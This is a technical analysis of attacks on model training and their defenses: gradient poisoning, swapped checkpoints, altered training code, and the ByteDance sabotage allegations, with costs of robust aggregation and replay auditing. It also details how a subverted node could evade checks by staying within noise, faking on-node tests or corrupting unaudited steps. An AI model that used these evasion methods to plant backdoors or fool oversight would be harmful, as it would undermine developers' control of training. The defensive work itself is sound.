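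Swaps also take little computing time to detect. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the number. If 16 machines each process 125 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte checkpoint at an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, they can compute the checksums in about two minutes while training continues. The developer has to sign the checksums with a key that the attacker cannot reach and verify them every time it loads a checkpoint.

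### Sabotage at ByteDance

Banerjee and Aarne's ranking leaves out attacks that introduce bugs or inefficiencies into the training infrastructure to slow a developer down. But they consider such attacks quite plausible, especially in an AI arms race between the United States and China. Something similar has already happened at ByteDance, though an intern was responsible.

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). ByteDance claims that the intern tampered with code that June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercialization technology team but did not affect its official projects.

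Rumors on Chinese social media put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and over $10 million. The Fortune article *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) repeated the $10 million figure in its headline. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated.

A court has since ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract and to forfeit all wages from the internship. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays this from Bloomberg, which saw the ruling. ByteDance has appealed, and the case is still open.

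Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts. In an October 2026 podcast, the intern admitted to stalling or stopping another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, but denied touching anyone else's experiments. Former colleagues, several of them writing under their own names, allege a campaign lasting from March to the end of July. They say the intern altered the optimizer so that training moved toward higher error, and doubled the size of each update while the logs still looked normal. They also say a change to how the software shuffled data made the faults impossible to reproduce.

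According to the colleagues, the team spent months treating these problems as a normal part of large-scale training. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts. One machine in a hundred would malfunction, and restarting it would fix the problem. On July 30, someone noticed that the source code of PyTorch, the library they used for training, had changed on one machine. These remain allegations. The colleagues' statement began circulating after the podcast came out, and the intern had not responded to it by October 13, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

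If the colleagues are right, the case shows that even fairly crude sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck for a long time. It also shows why defenses applied when gradients are combined, such as more robust averaging, would not be enough, because an altered optimizer misuses the average after the workers have computed it correctly. Comparing the installed software with an approved copy would have been an easy way to find the change. But Huxiu notes that researchers routinely modify PyTorch to debug their runs, so a strict check would interfere with normal work. ByteDance's security team was watching for outside intruders and data leaks, not for colleagues sabotaging one another.

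Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that another insider, an algorithm engineer, was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan in Beijing's first criminal case over the sabotage of an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders only moderately likely. The known cases here involve insiders, though a state would presumably be harder to catch. The ByteDance intern's colleagues also allege that the intern left a way to send commands to the system remotely, but neither report describes a backdoor in a model.

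### Comparing the routes

Compared with other ways to corrupt a model, using false gradients is difficult but leaves little evidence. Most of the other attacks give the attacker easier access or more control, and a developer can make several of them much harder without slowing training.

| Route | Access needed | Control over the result | Traces left | Cheapest defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | None | Low: filters may remove the text, and later training may weaken the effect | Documents in the dataset | Filtering, and records of where data came from |
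| Poisoned post-training data | Usually an insider or contractor | High | Examples in the dataset, possibly disguised | Limits on who can edit the data, with a log of changes |
| Crude changes to weights | Permission to write to the weights | Low: mostly damage | Zeros or a jump in the loss | Comparing the loss at successive checkpoints |
| Swapped checkpoint | Permission to write to storage, and usually a copy of the weights | Very high: the attacker can test the backdoor first | A file that fails its checksum | Signed checksums |
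| Altered training code | A login or a malicious update | High for delay, less certain for a backdoor | Changed files and login records | Comparing installed software with approved copies |
| Documents replaced on a node | One subverted node | Moderate: no filter, but later training may weaken the effect | A mismatch with the record of assigned documents | A protected record of assignments, with spot checks |
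| False gradients | One subverted node | Uncertain: averaging and later training work against the attacker | Almost none, unless the developer stores gradients | Alarms for large changes; small ones need costlier defenses |

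## The cost of combining gradients robustly

Alarms catch only large false gradients, so a developer who wants to limit the smaller ones has to change how the cluster combines its workers' results. In a plain average of N workers, one that sends g′ in place of the honest gradient g moves the result by

(g′ − g) / N

With N = 1,000 workers, an attacker who wants to move the average gradient by s can send g′ = g + 1,000s. Unless something limits the size of each worker's gradient, adding workers only forces the attacker to send bigger numbers.

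Developers commonly clip the averaged gradient, which means shrinking it to a set length if it is longer than that, without changing its direction. Clipping prevents a huge update, but it doesn't limit how much one worker can change the update's direction. If the gradients from 999 honest workers average to an arrow of length 1 that points north, and an attacker sends an arrow of length 1,000,000 that points east, the average of all 1,000 is about 1,000 east and 1 north. After it is clipped to length 1, it still points almost due east.

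An alarm like ByteDance's, which is triggered by a fivefold jump in gradient size, would catch that attempt but not a more careful one. If the attacker's arrow has length 4,800, the average is 4.8 east and 1 north. Its length is 4.9, just under the alarm's threshold. After clipping, the average is 0.98 east and 0.20 north.

### A limit on each worker

The remedy that takes the least computation is to clip every worker's gradient before averaging. If gradients are clipped to a maximum length of ρ, one of N workers can shift the average by at most 2ρ/N, which is 0.2% of ρ with 1,000 workers. The shift is largest when the worker replaces an honest gradient of length ρ with its exact opposite.

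The limit has to be fairly loose because one worker's gradient is noisy and usually much longer than the average, in which most of the noise cancels out. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each worker adds noise of length 10. Then ρ must be about 10 to leave honest gradients unchanged, and the attacker can shift the average by 0.02, or 2% of the true gradient, at every step.

A fixed limit is also hard to choose. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues) found that fixed clipping before another robust rule helped against some attacks and was useless or harmful against others. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive limit when training a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could take part, and each participant trained alone for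 30 steps, then sent in the change to its weights. The software scaled these changes relative to their median length so that no single change could dominate.

### Medians and trimmed means

Clipping leaves the attacker's gradient in the average, but two rules usually credited to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) can remove extreme values separately for each weight. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' values. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad workers it should tolerate.

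Suppose five workers compute gradients for one weight: A gets 1, B gets 1, C gets 2, D gets 2 and E gets 9. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end. An attacker then takes over worker A.

| Value that A sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| −1,000 | −197.2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 202.8 | 2 | 4.33 |

The attacker can push the average anywhere. The median doesn't move, and the trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest values. But both robust rules can be wrong even without an attack. In the first row, the correct answer is 3, and they miss it because they discard E's 9. Worker E may have been honest and the only one to receive a document about a rare subject.

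Both rules can work as long as fewer than half the workers are bad. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, note that no rule can guarantee a good result beyond that point. They rate each rule by a coefficient κ, defined so that the squared error of the result is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients. Leaving out constants, the coefficient for n workers is

- trimmed mean: f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))
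- median: (1 + f/(n − 2f))²
- best possible: f/(n − 2f)

With one bad worker in 1,000, the trimmed mean scores about 0.001, close to the best possible, while the median scores about 1. The median's guarantee hardly improves as bad workers become rarer, which makes it a poor choice against a single subverted node.

The variance in this definition adds up the noise in all the weights, which makes the bounds look better than they are when the model is large. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the error with the noise in the single noisiest direction. By that standard, the error bounds of the median and the trimmed mean grow with √d, where d is the number of weights, and √d is a million for a model with a trillion weights. An attacker can shift every weight by an amount too small to stand out, and the shifts add up to a large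 total change.

### Krum

Krum compares whole gradients instead of single weights. It scores each worker by summing the squared distances from its gradient to the n − f − 2 closest others, then uses only the gradient with the lowest score. It needs at least 2f + 3 workers, or five to tolerate a single faulty one, so it can't run in the 16-machine example, where only four gradients go into each layer's average.

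Because Krum discards nearly all the gradients it receives, it may need up to n times as many steps as averaging when nobody is attacking, according to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019). Practitioners therefore often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several gradients with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) recently proved a bound on how far Multi-Krum's result can be from the average of the honest gradients.

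A gradient's distance from the others is a weak sign of malice. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) shows that if a distance-based rule lets workers learn from one another, it must also let through manipulations of about the same size. A gradient that a worker computes correctly from poisoned documents can also look ordinary.

### Centered clipping with momentum

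An attacker can also stay within the normal noise and push in the same direction at every step. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proves that rules without a memory of earlier steps, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, can't fully defend against this. But the proof requires a minimum number of bad workers, which grows with the length of training. For 100,000 steps the minimum is about 50, so the result doesn't cover one subverted node among 1,000.

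Their remedy has two parts. The first, centered clipping, starts from the previous step's result v and limits how far each worker can pull away from it:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖)

Here ‖gᵢ − v‖ is the distance from worker i's gradient to v, and τ is the maximum distance counted for any worker. One worker can move the result at most τ/n from v in any direction.

The second part is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. Averaging over about 100 steps would cut noise of length 10 to about 1, while a steady push in one direction would keep its full size. With less noise for the attacker to hide in, the developer can set a much smaller τ.

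Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25 workers, usually with five of them bad, and centered clipping did best in almost every test. The formal guarantee is weaker and holds only when at most a tenth of the workers are bad. It allows a squared error of up to 4,000ρ² times the fraction of bad workers, where ρ now measures the typical distance between two honest gradients. With one bad worker in 1,000, the permitted error is twice that distance. The researchers did not try to keep the constant small in their proof, so the experiments are better evidence of how well the method works than the bound is.

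### Communication

Clusters usually combine gradients by all-reduce, in which the workers add up the gradients among themselves. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) explains why this matters for robust rules. In an efficient all-reduce, each worker transfers data in proportion to d, the number of weights in the model, however many workers there are. A central server that collects every gradient from n workers has to handle n times d. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, 1,000 workers would send such a server 2,000 terabytes per step.

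Many versions of all-reduce add gradients together as they pass from worker to worker. A machine that receives a partial sum can't separate the gradients in it, so it can't take their median or measure one worker's contribution.

One version, butterfly all-reduce, keeps the workers' gradients separate until they are combined. With n workers, it cuts each gradient into n slices and assigns one slice to each worker, who collects everyone's version of that slice, combines them and sends back the result. The worker can take a median or a trimmed mean as easily as an average, with no extra traffic. Gorbunov and colleagues apply centered clipping to each slice in this way. Their protocol adds about n² numbers to what each worker transfers. For 1,000 workers that is a million numbers, which is negligible compared with a trillion weights.

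The worker that combines a slice may be the subverted node, so the protocol has each worker publish a fingerprint of its result before the group draws a random direction. Every worker then publishes one number, computed from its own clipped gradient and that direction. If the slice is correct, these numbers sum to zero. The protocol also recomputes some randomly chosen gradients to catch workers that send false ones.

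A combining rule doesn't help if the attacker can bypass it. For *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) had to modify TensorFlow, a widely used training library. TensorFlow let any machine run operations on any other, so one bad worker could have overwritten the shared weights.

Internet training avoids some of the traffic by compressing what participants send. In the 72-billion-weight run, each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each number and 12 bits for its position. That comes to about 2 gigabytes per participant every 30 steps, small enough for everyone to download the selected contributions separately. A developer that sends full gradients at every step can't do this. In *Agora* (2026), a system for training over the internet, the organizer's own machines collect the contributions and take a plain average. Since those machines receive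 each contribution separately, they could apply a robust rule instead.

### Memory and computation

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than traffic. In fully sharded training, workers combine each layer's gradient as soon as they compute it, then discard their own copy. Krum, or a limit on a worker's whole gradient, can't be applied until the last layer is finished, so each worker would have to keep its full gradient until then. For the trillion-weight model, that gradient takes up 2 terabytes, over three times the memory of a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Setting a separate limit for each layer avoids the problem, but an attacker can then reach the limit in every layer.

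Worker momentum can't use this workaround, because each worker must keep its running average from one step to the next. A developer could treat a group of 128 GPUs as one worker, following the grouping that Arcee used for Trinity Large, and store about 16 gigabytes of the running average on each GPU. On 2,048 GPUs, that leaves 16 workers to compare. One compromised machine would corrupt its whole group's gradient, which makes up a sixteenth of the average across workers, and a rule that rejected that gradient would also discard the work of 127 or so uncompromised GPUs.

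The arithmetic is cheaper than it looks. Krum's distances take about n²d operations, at two operations per weight for each of roughly n²/2 pairs of workers. Training a model that uses all its weights for every token takes about six operations per weight per token, or 6dB for a batch of B tokens. The comparisons therefore add a share of

n² / (6B)

With 1,000 workers, Krum's comparisons take about 4% as much compute as training for a batch of 4 million tokens, and 0.3% for 60 million. With 2,048 workers and the smaller batch, the figure rises to 17%. The number of weights cancels out, so the percentage falls with a larger batch but not with a larger model. The estimate assumes that GPUs run the comparisons as efficiently as they train.

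Some rules give much better protection in high dimensions, but their computing time used to grow at least as fast as d², which is far too slow for a modern model. RandEigen, a rule of this kind from Lee and colleagues, has a running time that grows almost in proportion to n times d. It finds the direction in which the gradients differ most, removes those that lie unusually far out along it, and repeats until the spread stabilizes. Its error bound doesn't grow with the number of weights. It was about 15 times as fast as the earlier method for vectors of 1,000 numbers, and more than 300 times as fast above 8,000.

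The proof assumes that fewer than one worker in 12 is bad, although RandEigen still worked in tests with one in five. Lee and colleagues caution that an attack might succeed without shifting any single step by much, which RandEigen is not designed to stop.

### The price when nobody attacks

Most training steps will involve no attacker, so the main drawback of a robust rule is its effect on honest gradients. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error with no attacker grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. They found a similar trade-off in how fast training converges.

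Suppose that, of n workers, f send x as the gradient for some weight and the rest send 0. A rule that tolerates f bad workers has to return something close to 0, because all f values of x might be false. If they are correct, the right answer is fx/n, and the rule has made an error of that size. With 1,000 workers, the error is at most 0.1% of x if the rule tolerates one bad worker, and 10% if it tolerates 100. A developer worried about one subverted node should therefore set f to 1 or 2, well below the theoretical limit of nearly half the workers.

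Honest gradients can easily look like this. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognize handwritten digits on 16 workers, with no attackers. Half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits, and its accuracy never rose above 75%. Trimmed means and centered clipping did not have this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language data is prone to the same kind of imbalance, since rare words and subjects produce rare but important gradients.

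Even without imbalance, the median wastes data. If the workers are honest and their values follow a bell curve, the median of many values is about as noisy as an average of 64% of them.

Yang, Shi and Li (2024) point out in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that larger batches reduce these losses by making each worker's gradient less noisy. In tests by Damaskinos and colleagues, the median matched plain averaging after the same number of updates when each worker used 250 images, but never reached the same accuracy with 20. Even in a huge frontier batch, each worker's share may be small. A batch of 4 to 60 million tokens, divided among 2,048 workers, gives each one 2,000 to 29,000 tokens, which may be only a few documents.

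### Why pipelines get little protection

All these rules rely on honest copies of a layer producing similar gradients, since each copy processes a sample of the same data. The activations that one pipeline stage passes to the next come from particular documents that no other machine has processed, so there are no comparable activations to take a median of.

A robust rule can act only when the copies of each layer combine their weight gradients, after the false activations have spread through the pipeline. In the 16-machine example, a trimmed mean could still limit the damage by dropping the highest and lowest of the four values for each weight, but it would discard half the values even when all the machines are honest. If the attacker controls two machines in different pipelines, half of the copies are bad and no rule is reliable. Whether a robust rule works therefore depends on the share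 of model copies that contain a bad machine, which can be large even when few machines are bad. For this reason, Dolatabadi and colleagues put separate monitors between the stages.

### What has been measured

None of these works measured how much a robust rule reduces throughput when training a frontier model. The per-worker limit has the best record, since the 72-billion-weight run used it throughout, but that model is about 28 times smaller than the 2-trillion-weight model in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*. The run also scored contributions by how much they improved the loss, so its success doesn't show what drawbacks or benefits the limit has on its own.

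The most detailed timings come from Damaskinos and colleagues, who used 19 workers without GPUs to train an image classifier with 1.75 million weights. With no attackers, Multi-Krum took 19% longer than standard TensorFlow to reach half the final accuracy, and Bulyan, a stricter rule that builds on Krum, took 43% longer. The rules account for only part of these delays, because the framework was 7% slower than standard TensorFlow even with a plain average. Gorbunov and colleagues tested their protocol on a language model, ALBERT-large, with nearly half the workers malicious, but that model has only about 18 million weights.

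Estimates for a frontier run are most reliable for communication and memory, because these can be calculated by counting the numbers that workers send and store. The 0.3% to 17% estimate for Krum's arithmetic is rougher, because real software seldom runs at full efficiency. The effect on learning is the hardest to predict. RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2% without an attack, but nobody knows how to convert that into a large language model's loss of quality or the extra training needed to make up for it. A developer could get a first estimate by training the same smaller model twice, once with a plain average and once with the robust rule.

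## The cost of checking gradients by recomputing them

A robust rule compares a gradient with those of other workers, so it can misclassify an unusual gradient as false. A developer who repeats the calculation from the same weights and documents knows what the gradient should have been. Recomputation can also check the activations in a pipeline, which robust rules don't protect. Repeating the whole run on a second cluster doubles the computation, while repeating one step in a thousand adds 0.1%.

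Cryptography could in principle make recomputing gradients unnecessary, because a machine can produce a short mathematical proof that it ran a program correctly. But according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. At that rate, proving a 54-day training run would take almost 1,500 years on the same hardware.

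### What developers already pay to catch faulty chips

Developers already recompute parts of their training runs to catch silent data corruption from faulty chips. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. It sometimes makes the loss jump, but it can also go unnoticed and leave the finished model slightly worse.

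*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which ByteDance uses to find these faults while training continues. AEGIS starts with tests that need little computation. One of them uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computation in training. Suppose a GPU multiplies the row (2, 5) by a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (4, 2). The result is (26, 12), which sums to 38. Summing each row of the matrix first gives 4 and 6, and 2 × 4 + 5 × 6 is also 38. If a faulty chip returned 27 instead of 26, the totals would differ. For large matrices, calculating the total from the row sums takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

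Rounding can hide such errors, so AEGIS adds up the results before the chip rounds them to the low precision used in training. When Lei and colleagues used the rounded results instead, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for the test to find them as reliably.

Another test compares activations that training software often computes twice anyway. To save memory, the software discards them after the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. The two sets should be identical, so AEGIS reduces each to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. This kind of test found 12 of the 18 incidents that ByteDance recorded.

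If the matrix test gives a suspicious result, AEGIS saves the numbers involved and repeats the calculation later, while the GPU waits for other pipeline stages. If AEGIS confirms an error, operators can replace the GPU and return to an earlier checkpoint.

The 18 incidents occurred over 35 million GPU-hours and involved 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure. AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because ByteDance ran the matrix test on a sample of operations. With the test always on, the overhead averaged about 1.6%, or 2.35% for a version that covered more of the backward pass. Of eight machines with known faults, AEGIS identified all of them, while the manufacturer's diagnostics took hours and identified two.

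A run like Llama 3's, which took about 21 million GPU-hours, would have 11 such incidents at ByteDance's average rate. The rate fell as engineers removed bad GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and runs every operation twice. It too uses the activations that the software recomputes anyway. It repeats most of the other operations while GPUs are waiting for data from one another, so it has to keep the inputs in memory until then. If memory runs short, it repeats the quickest operations immediately, which delays training.

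SpareTrain reduces training speed by 3 to 14%. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, unprotected training processed 346 tokens per second, SpareTrain processed 299, and a simpler system that repeated every calculation immediately processed 226. The simpler system lost only 35% because it didn't repeat the communication between machines. SpareTrain's tests used at most 32 GPUs, whereas ByteDance measured AEGIS's overhead on jobs with around 10,000.

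### Why these checks don't stop an attacker

AEGIS and SpareTrain run their checks on the suspect machine itself. That is good enough for catching a faulty chip, because its errors aren't deliberately hidden and seldom repeat exactly. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong.

An attacker who controls the machine also controls the check. Malicious software could compute the correct gradient, pass every test, and change the gradient just before sending it. It could also report matching fingerprints for calculations that don't match. If it only swapped documents, it wouldn't need to falsify anything, because the gradients would be correct for the swapped documents. AEGIS caught a bug in ByteDance's training software, so it might also catch careless tampering.

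Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) reduce recomputation by repeating the latest training step only when an update looks harmful (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*). They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The method is of little use against an attacker who keeps each change too small to look harmful.

Comparing results between machines can fail if the attacker knows when the comparison is happening. To find a faulty machine that other tests have missed, ByteDance replays a shortened version of the job on small groups of machines, then regroups them and replays it again. In an example from Wan and colleagues, with 24 machines in groups of four, only the faulty machine is in a failing group both times. ByteDance can also have every machine compute the same known training step and compare the answers. A subverted node could return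 correct results during either test and incorrect ones afterwards.

### Making the check hold against an attacker

To catch a malicious node, the developer has to recompute its work on hardware the attacker doesn't control. The developer could use a small pool of GPUs with its own administrators and passwords, so that an intruder in the main cluster doesn't automatically get access to the pool.

The cluster must also record its work before anyone chooses which steps to check. At the end of each step, the workers publish hashes (secure checksums) of the starting weights, documents, random seeds and results, so that any later change to them can be detected. The developer then picks steps at random to replay. An attacker who knew the selection in advance would corrupt only the other steps, and one who could rewrite the record afterwards would replace the corrupted results with honest ones.

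*SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training runs in scientific research, follows this order. It can take its random numbers from a blockchain's next block, which doesn't exist yet when the workers commit. Su and colleagues do much the same for training on rented machines. A developer checking its own cluster could use a random number generator on an isolated computer.

A valid hash does not show that anyone did the calculation correctly, as *ReplayAudit* (2026) points out in a proposal for auditing outsourced training, because a false gradient has a valid hash too.

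A worker could also record a correct gradient and send a different one. The developer can detect this by replaying the whole step, from the old weights to the new ones, and comparing the result with the weights the cluster used next. Because this replay also covers the averaging and the optimizer, it would expose an altered optimizer like the one in the allegations against the ByteDance intern, provided the pool runs an approved copy of the code.

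The pool needs an independent list of the documents assigned to each worker. Otherwise, it will recompute gradients from any swapped documents and miss the swap. Checking the documents takes much less compute than recomputing gradients, so the developer can do it at every step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recommends this check to defend against poisoning and backdoors, but the check doesn't detect a false gradient computed from the right documents.

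### How many steps to replay

Suppose the developer replays a randomly chosen share p of all steps, and the attacker has corrupted k of them. Each corrupted step escapes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of steps replayed | 1 corrupted step | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
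| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The formula treats each step as a separate draw. Drawing a fixed number of steps gives slightly better odds of detection. For example, *Trusting What You Cannot See* puts the chance of catching at least one bad unit at about 65% when an auditor checks 1% of 1,000 units of work, 100 of which are bad.

Random replay therefore works well only against long campaigns. A developer who replays 1% of steps reaches a 95% chance of noticing an attack only after about 300 corrupted steps. Souly and colleagues created backdoors with 250 poisoned documents, which gives a rough sense of how many steps an attack might need. If a false gradient had the effect of one such document, the attacker would need 250 corrupted steps, and the developer would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If each gradient had the effect of five documents, 50 steps would be enough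 and the chance would fall to 39%. But Souly and colleagues found signs that concentrating the poison makes it less effective, which would push the attacker toward a longer campaign.

To be sure of catching a single corrupted step, the developer would have to repeat the whole run. Arun and colleagues propose a version of this for customers who rent computing power. Two providers do the same job, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation in that step where they disagree. The referee recomputes only that operation. The customer gets the right answer as long as one provider is honest, but pays for at least twice the computation.

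The figures in the table assume that replaying a bad step always detects it. If replay detects only one bad step in ten, replaying 1% of steps is equivalent to replaying 0.1% with perfect detection, and the chance of catching at least one of 500 corrupted steps drops from 99.3% to 39%.

### Why honest results can differ

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how rounding makes the order of additions matter. In single precision, adding 0.000001 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding the first sum discards the small number. Subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding 0.000001 preserves it.

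A GPU's many processing units calculate parts of a gradient in parallel and commonly add them to the total in whatever order they finish. When Qiang and colleagues repeated the same backward pass ten times, the largest difference in any number averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention (the operation that relates each token to others in the text).

An attacker can hide changes within such differences if an auditor has to tolerate them. A separate limit for each number has the same weakness as the median, because many small shifts can add up. *SciCheck* instead measures the distance between the replay's final weights and the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the replayed part of training. This limits the total change, but the developer still has to decide how much difference to accept.

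The problem gets worse when the auditor replays a long stretch of training on a different type of GPU. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that models trained on different GPU types drifted further and further apart, even with the same data order and random seed. They also cite attacks that forged training records for earlier schemes based on approximate comparisons of weights.

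### What exact repeatability costs

If the software always adds numbers in the same order, the developer needs no tolerance when comparing the original and recomputed gradients. The developer can then compare hashes, and even a one-bit difference shows that something went wrong.

The main difficulty is the backward pass of attention. Qiang and colleagues report that the repeatable mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for this operation, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. They consider the slowdown minimal for most other operations. If the backward pass of attention normally takes a tenth of each training step, the worst case makes the whole step about 6% longer.

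Newer software has greatly reduced this loss. Qiang and colleagues reordered the work so that processing units spend less time waiting for one another. Complete layers ran about 5% faster on average than with FlashAttention-3's repeatable mode. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) rounds the partial results to whole numbers on a shared scale before adding them, since whole numbers give the same total in any order. On an H100 GPU, this repeatable version ran 5% faster than the fastest ordinary one.

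The Chinese company DeepSeek has made its training software fully repeatable, partly for debugging, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. AEGIS also requires repeatability, at least for the operations it checks. A developer that already has repeatable training for purposes like debugging can use it against attackers with no extra overhead.

The replay must also match some of the original run's conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs of trained models gave identical results when the GPU type, software versions, number format and division of matrices among GPUs stayed the same. Spreading the layers over one, two or four GPUs made no difference. If this also holds for training, a small pool of GPUs can replay the work of a large cluster, but it must add up the workers' gradients in the original order.

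Exact agreement between different types of GPU costs more:

- Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of additions on all hardware. It added less than 30% to the time for large matrix multiplications, but about 60% for training a model with 1 billion weights.
- Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate with extra digits and record which way it rounded in close cases, so that the auditor could do the same. Training took 20 to 40% longer and auditing 30 to 70% longer, on models with at most 117 million weights.

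A developer can avoid these costs by reserving GPUs of the same type for the pool. But if someone tampered with that GPU's design, the pool's chips could produce the same wrong result, and the check would pass.

### Storage, delay and extra computation

To replay a step, the pool needs the weights and optimizer state from just before it. At 12 bytes per weight, they take up 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Keeping a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 million terabytes.

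Saving a copy every 100 steps reduces this to 12,000 terabytes, but the pool then has to start each replay from the last saved copy. *SciCheck* avoids wasted work by replaying whole segments between copies, but an attacker can concentrate the corruption in a few segments. With 100-step segments, 500 corrupted steps in a row touch at most six segments, and a developer who replays 1% of segments has less than a 6% chance of catching any of them. The formula still works if k is the number of corrupted segments.

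It would be better to save the state before each step, randomly decide whether to check the step after the workers have committed to their results, and delete the copy if the step isn't selected. ByteDance's checkpoint system suggests that this is practical, since it saves every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. Hashing a model with 8 billion weights took Arun and colleagues about 15 seconds on one processor. At that rate, hashing a trillion weights spread over 256 machines would take roughly 7 seconds per step, and ordinary processors could do it while the GPUs train.

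The pool also needs enough memory to replay a step. Training a trillion-weight model takes about 16 terabytes of GPU memory before counting activations, so the pool needs at least 25 machines with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. These 200 GPUs are 1.2% of a cluster the size of Llama 3's. If they work as efficiently as the cluster, they can replay just over 1% of the steps, taking 14 minutes for a step that took the cluster 10 seconds. Since the pool holds a complete copy of the model, it needs the same protection against theft as the cluster.

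Replaying 1% of a run takes as many GPU-hours as a 1% slowdown, but it doesn't delay the run because the pool works alongside the cluster. However, the developer could have used the pool's 200 GPUs for training.

| Method | Slowdown of the run | Extra computation on other machines | Protection against a subverted node |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.86% in production | None | Little: the node can falsify the check |
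| SpareTrain | 3–14% | None | Little, for the same reason |
| Replaying 1% of steps | Up to about 1% for saving states, plus any cost of repeatability | 1% | Good against hundreds of corrupted steps, poor against a few |
| Repeating the whole run | Similar | 100% | Good, if the second cluster is honest |

A failed replay identifies one corrupted step but not when the attack began. If an attacker corrupts every step and the developer replays 1% of them, an average of 99 corrupted steps will pass before the developer catches one. The developer can't safely resume from the latest checkpoint, because it already contains the effects of those steps. The developer would have to keep some older checkpoints and replay the steps between them to find where the corruption started.

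## Deciding for a run on the developer's own cluster

A pool of machines that replays 1% of training steps costs about as much computing as a 1% slowdown. Whether it is a good purchase depends on who might attack the run, which easier routes the developer has left open, and what else the money could buy. A developer can work through the decision in this order:

1. Name the attacker and what that attacker wants.
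2. List the routes that are still open to that attacker.
3. Estimate how much each defense would lower the chance of a successful attack by any route.
4. Compare the loss avoided with the cost in money and time, and with the next best use of both.

The developer has to decide which attackers to defend against first, because some purchases can't be changed later. For example, the building requirements in Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for security level 5 depend on whether the developer is guarding only against theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage and theft of algorithms.

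The third step covers success by any route because attackers can switch routes. If an attacker wants a backdoor and can still edit the post-training data, a perfect defense against false gradients may leave the chance of a backdoor almost unchanged.

### The break-even rule

A defense pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of a successful attack without the defense, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss from a successful attack, and C is the cost of the lost training speed. The smallest worthwhile cut in the probability is therefore C / L.

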